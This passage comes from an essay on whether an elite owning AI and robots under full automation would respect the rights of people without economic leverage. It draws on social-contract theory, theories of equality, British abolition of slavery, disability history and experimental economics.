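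The same limit would stop the owners from seizing the weager group's land. But if the owners could take it without risk, it is hard to see why self-interest would lead them to accept the limit. Gauthier acknowledged that among unequals, one side may do best by coercing the other. He also accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Under full automation, most people might also fall outside such a morality.

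### Rights that do not depend on usefulness

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it. A dockworker's labour has a price, so a cheaper robot can take its place. Kant thought the dockworker himself has dignity because he can act on moral principles, and that nothing can replace him. Yet Kant did not give everyone equal standing, and in 1797 he argued that men who depended on a private employer for their living, and all women, should not vote.

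John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either Clara or the man without a job would be unlikely to agree to rules that gave the man nothing. However, Rawls adopted Hume's idea that questions of justice arise among people of roughly similar power, and he assumed that everyone could cooperate fully over a whole life.

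The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that Rawls had combined two incompatible ideas, mutual advantage and impartiality. Impartiality requires rules that nobody could reasonably reject, however little power they have. Barry chose it because people usually think justice matters most where power is most unequal. An impartial division of the 100 sacks might be equal or might favour the hungriest, but it would not leave anyone with nothing when robots guarded the grain. The weakness of impartiality is that it gives people a reason to act only if they already want to treat others fairly, though Barry thought most people have some such desire.

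Allen Buchanan made a different objection to mutual advantage in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If only contributors have rights, then people's rights depend on whether they can contribute, which depends on how cooperation is organised. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Buchanan and three colleagues, compares this with a family choosing a card game. The adults may prefer bridge, but the small children can join in only if everyone plays something simpler. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's complaint that justice as reciprocity cannot judge the choice of how to cooperate, because it applies only once the contributors are known. Schmidtz still puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, though he thinks it is only one element of justice.

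Buchanan's objection is especially strong against owners of AI, because they would have helped to build an economy in which nobody else was useful and could then cite that uselessness as a reason to deny other people rights. Buchanan preferred what he called subject-centred justice, which bases rights on facts about the person, such as their needs, not on what they can do for or to others.

In *Beyond the social contract*, Nussbaum (2004) argues that theories of mutual advantage among rough equals leave out people with cognitive disabilities, as well as animals. She describes a person as a social and needy animal whose dignity does not depend on being productive. In her view, a just society must bring everyone up to a decent level of certain capabilities, such as health, play and some control over their surroundings. Everyone starts life as a helpless infant and many people end it needing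 care, so she thinks a theory designed for independent adults covers only part of anyone's life.

### What people are equal in

People differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and self-control, so critics ask what makes them equals. Whatever natural quality a philosopher picks as the basis of equality, some people seem to have more of it than others. In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall drew the harsh conclusion that the well-being of many Chinese and Black people might have to give way to a higher life for a smaller number of whites.

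Rawls based equal standing on what he called a range property. Two points inside a circle are equally inside it, even if one is closer to the centre. Likewise, he thought, everyone who can form a plan of life and has a sense of justice has equal standing, and having more of these abilities doesn't raise it. For Hobbes, too, people are equals if they can kill each other, and being able to do it more easily brings no extra rights.

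Richard Arneson objected that this makes the line look arbitrary. Suppose we could score people's ability to reason from 0 to 100 and put the line at 50. It would be strange for the gap between 49 and 51 to matter enormously and the gap between 51 and 99 not to matter at all. Hobbes has an answer, because anyone who can kill you is dangerous enough to make peace with. It is less obvious why being able to reason fairly well should count as much as being able to reason brilliantly.

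Ian Carter suggested in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that respecting people means declining to measure their abilities further once they meet a minimum threshold. An election official, for example, hands a ballot to each adult without asking how wisely they will use it. Carter's view is better at explaining how citizens should treat one another than why they should start doing so. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Jeremy Waldron argues mainly against Rashdall's view. He bases people's equality on several abilities together, including reason, love and moral choice, and argues that these matter too much in every life for differences of degree to justify ranking them.

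People with the most severe cognitive disabilities may fall below any such line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice*, many philosophers regard them as a "limit case" for theories that base justice on an agreement. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, discusses people who from birth have lacked self-consciousness and hardly responded to anyone. He suggests that the usual view that society should compensate people in proportion to their disadvantage may not apply to them, even though their disadvantage is extreme. Waldron replies that they are still human beings, whose lives went badly wrong before these abilities could develop. This may not convince someone who does not already believe that being human matters.

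Other arguments do not depend on a shared ability. Peter Singer has long argued that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. His rule gives similar interests the same weight, so equal pain counts equally whoever feels it. This covers everyone who can suffer, but it also covers animals, and it does not by itself give anyone a vote.

None of these replies is complete, but the objection does little to help those who want to rule. They would also need to say which quality matters, where to draw the lines between ranks, and why having more of that quality entitles anyone to power over others. Intelligence would be an awkward choice for the owners of AI, because their machines might be more intelligent than they are.

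### Doing right when it is expensive

Economists can test what happens when one side of a bargain loses its leverage. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse. Reviews of many experiments found that people offered about 40 percent on average in the ultimatum game (Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2004) and gave about 28 percent in the dictator game (Engel, 2011), so much of the generosity remained. But when Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had people earn the money first and kept their choices anonymous, at least 95 percent gave nothing. Experiments with small sums are weak evidence of how owners would treat a population, though many owners, like the players in that last experiment, think they earned what they have.

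Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, from 1807 to 1867, is better evidence. When it began, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that the campaign cost Britain nearly 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. For comparison, rich countries' development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national product between 1975 and 1996, excluding aid that had to be spent on the donor's own goods.

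Most of this was income Britain gave up, not money it spent. Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts cost only 0.05 percent of income a year, and compensation to slave owners another 0.09 percent. Giving up the slave trade and the sale of supplies to slave traders cost 0.55 percent, and lower exports to the British West Indies cost 0.54 percent. The separate items add up to 1.95 percent. The total apparently leaves out lost exports to West Africa, perhaps because they overlap with the sales to slave traders. The estimate is probably still too high, since merchants who lost this business could put their ships and money to other uses. But even a third of the estimate would be a large sacrifice by modern standards.

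Most of the campaigners were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape find that these campaigners cared less about the equality of all people than about the sins of their own country. They saw slavery as part of a corrupt order that also oppressed them at home, and they feared that God would punish England for it. They had little respect for African cultures. Nevertheless, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

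The Dissenters also made up about 21 percent of the electorate after the reform of 1832, and the main parties were never more than 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857. Kaufmann and Pape argue that governments therefore usually found it safest to give the Dissenters what they wanted. Conviction also mattered inside Parliament. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied votes to end the expensive naval patrols and found that ideology was the dominant reason for keeping them.

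Enslaved people on ships to Cuba had no leverage over the British government, but the campaigners who spoke for them, such as the Dissenters, did. If a small elite needed nobody's votes or work, such campaigners could appeal only to its conscience.

Enslaved people in Britain's colonies had some leverage. In December 1831, between 20,000 and 60,000 of Jamaica's 300,000 enslaved people rebelled in the Baptist War. According to the Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, the rebels damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, and the forces that suppressed them reportedly killed around 500 people. Ward (2022), in a work of the same title, calls the revolt the immediate cause of Parliament's vote to abolish slavery in 1833. Age of Revolutions' *Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017) goes further, arguing that revolutionary struggle in the colonies won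 emancipation and that British abolitionism was useful propaganda for it.

Some new evidence supports a large role for revolts. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, an unpublished working paper by Leon-Ablan (2024), compares English and Welsh constituencies by how many residents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts. Members of parliament from the more affected constituencies were more likely to support abolition, and Leon-Ablan estimates that revolts explain between 37 and 43 votes. He thinks revolts made owners more willing to accept compensation by lowering the profit they expected from slavery. For example, an owner who expects £40 of future profit from a slave would refuse £25 in compensation, but would have reason to accept it if a revolt cut the expected profit to £20. In Jamaica, the price of slaves did fall after a large revolt. Parliament paid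 the owners £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's annual product, and the enslaved people got nothing.

Revolt and conscience worked together in British abolition. After the Baptist War, planters' militias burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which outraged many British voters who belonged to those denominations. The revolts explain less about Britain's patrols against the slave trade, since captives bound for Brazil could not threaten British property. Brazil's abolition suggests that people find it easier to do right when it costs them little. In *Frontier Planters, Immigrants, and the Abolition of Slavery in Brazil*, Seyler and Silve studied legislative votes from 1884 to 1888 and found that districts that relied heavily on slaves opposed emancipation, while districts where immigrants could do the work were more likely to support it.

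The end of slavery did not bring equal standing either. Property requirements kept nearly all freed Jamaicans from voting. After a rebellion at Morant Bay in 1865, the island's assembly gave up its powers to the British Crown before Black voters could control it.

### Disabled people, children and animals

Disabled people have been in most danger when officials judged them by their usefulness. Between January 1940 and August 1941, the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients, whom its propaganda described as useless mouths to feed. On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, denounced the killings as murder. He also appealed to his listeners' self-interest, warning that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would wounded soldiers when they came home. Hitler stopped the gassings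 three weeks later, but doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians disagree about how much the sermon contributed to ending the gassings.

Later improvements often came through relatives. In 1972, parents sued over Willowbrook, a New York institution that held more than 5,000 people with intellectual disabilities in filthy, crowded wards, and the state closed it in 1987. Disabled people also put pressure on governments. In 1977, protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination. These gains are incomplete. *A life of one's own* (2013) describes disabled people as effectively excluded from social and political life in most advanced societies. Many American states still let judges take the vote away from people under guardianship.

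Children have even less power of their own. In August 1833, the same month it abolished slavery, the British Parliament banned children under nine from working in most textile mills. Factory owners objected, and so did some parents who needed the wages. But this case doesn't cleanly test whether morality can protect people without leverage, because most children have parents who would fight for them, and governments expect them to become workers, soldiers and voters. Under full automation, governments would no longer need them as workers or soldiers, so only their parents' love and their future votes would still protect them.

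Animals come closest to Hume's imagined creatures, and many people treat them gently when this takes little sacrifice. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, more than sixty years before its first general law against cruelty to children. Voters also sometimes accept higher prices to protect animals. In 2018, nearly 63 percent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs and meat from animals kept in very small spaces. But people still kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds. Most people don't think animals are their equals, so an elite that saw everyone else as fellow human beings would probably treat them much better. The comparison would be more worrying if the elite stopped seeing them that way.

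All these groups owe much of their protection to people who had leverage and cared about them. If nearly everyone lost leverage at once, they would have to rely on friends and relatives among the owners, which most people don't have.

### Insurance and habit

Members of an elite may support equal rights because they or their children might need them. Suppose Clara thinks she has a 5 percent chance of losing everything, and that a guarantee of basic rights would be worth 1,000 to her if she did. The guarantee is then worth up to 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to her today. If her robots reduce the risk to 0.1 percent, it is worth only 1.

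Some evidence suggests that politicians think this way. Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that parties afraid of losing power set up stronger constitutional courts to protect themselves once they are out of office. He compared Taiwan, Mongolia and South Korea, and found the strongest court in South Korea, where no party could be confident of winning. In Taiwan, one party dominated and the court began with less power.

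But owners who fear one another could insure only themselves, by agreeing that any owner who falls keeps a house, an income and a fair trial. Aristocrats in many countries had the right to be tried by other aristocrats. To support rights for everyone, Clara has to believe that she could end up as an ordinary person, or that a privilege for fallen owners would be easier to take away than a right everyone shares. The second belief is reasonable, for the same reason that widely held shares are harder to confiscate.

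Habits of equal treatment could also protect people for a while after the reasons for them disappeared. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2016) studied Italian cities that had governed themselves in the Middle Ages. Centuries after losing their independence, these cities have more non-profit associations than similar cities nearby, and their schoolchildren cheat less in national tests. People who grew up treating others as equals may likewise go on doing so without working out whether it still benefits them. Officials, judges and engineers who had sworn to uphold equal rights might feel ashamed to abandon those rights.

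But habits of inequality last too. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) found that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough, which favoured men's strength, still favour less equal roles for women. The citizens of those Italian cities also still needed one another as neighbours, customers and workers, and nobody has observed how long a habit of equality lasts when one side needs nothing from the other. It would probably last longest if owners and everyone else still went to the same schools and married one another, and it could fade within a generation or two if they lived apart.

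### Why reformers appeal to self-interest

People who believe in equal rights for moral reasons often make practical arguments for them, because they need support from people who don't share their morals. In 1806, the British government presented a partial ban on the slave trade as a way to avoid strengthening colonies that might soon be returned to France. When an opponent accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, Grenville replied that if so he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". Abolitionists later warned slave owners that if they didn't accept emancipation, they might lose all their property in a revolt. The owners had good reason to take this warning seriously if Leon-Ablan is right about the votes in Parliament.

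A reformer can likewise tell Clara that she would lose less from a fair share for everyone than from a revolt. To accept this, she only has to change her mind about the risk. She may also trust this argument more than an appeal to her conscience, because she can see why the reformer expects her to agree.

A pragmatic argument may help one excluded group at another's expense. In 1903, the Mississippi suffragist Belle Kearney told a national convention that votes for women would secure white supremacy, since white women outnumbered Black voters in the South. Her argument offered politicians a real advantage, but it supported equality only between white men and white women.

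A threat also gives the powerful a reason to remove the danger instead of granting equal rights. If Clara supports equal rights only because poor people might wreck her data centres, better robot guards would serve her just as well. The pragmatic argument works best when people use it to win protections that outlast the threat, such as a constitution that officials obey and ownership spread among millions of people.

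Self-interest may even weaken people's other reasons for doing right. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres, apparently because parents now saw the extra care as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Findings about parents may not apply to rulers, but people who have learned to see rights as a concession made to keep the peace might feel little obligation to respect them once peace no longer depended on it.

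One of the British abolitionists' pragmatic arguments was that free workers would grow sugar as cheaply as slaves, and it proved wrong. Kaufmann and Pape report that protecting sugar grown by free workers from foreign competition cost British consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. After Parliament ended this protection, sugar production in Cuba and Brazil rose sharply, and slave traders shipped more people across the Atlantic to grow it. But in 1850 Parliament voted to keep its naval patrols against the slave trade, which many members had never expected to make anyone in Britain richer.
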